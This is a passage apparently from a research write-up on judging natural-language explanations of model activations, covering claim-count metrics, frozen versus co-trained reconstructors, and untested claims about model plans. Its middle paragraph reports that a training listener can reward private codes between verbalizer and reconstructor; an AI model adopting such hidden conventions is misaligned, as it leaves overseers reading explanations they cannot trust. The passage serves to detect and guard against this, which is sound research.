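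The percentage of claims that are true can mislead on its own. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, four of them true, and after retraining it makes three, all true. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 100%, but the reader has one fewer true claim. Reporting the counts shows both changes. Claims that the passage contradicts also need to be counted separately from claims it leaves undecided, because a claim the passage doesn't support may still be a correct reading of the activation. Lek and colleagues' three judges cover much of this, because each sees only the material it needs.

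These tests should use a listener that took no part in training. During the first 200 rounds of Flow-NLA training on Qwen, the reconstructor's score improved by 38.8 units on the explanations that the verbalizer was writing by then, but by only 5.7 units on explanations from the warm start, because the reconstructor was adapting to the verbalizer's current wording. Lek and colleagues therefore also scored the texts with a frozen reconstructor. It rated the later explanations above the early ones (0.466 against 0.332), so the verbalizer had also improved somewhat. Dingeto's template stories showed that an outside listener can also expose private codes that the training listener rewards. The outside listener should ideally come from a different model family and a different warm start, because two listeners with similar training may share conventions.

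None of these measures covers claims about what a model plans or suspects. Researchers could list such claims separately and mark each one as unchecked until they have tested it with an experiment on the model, such as steering it or changing its prompt.
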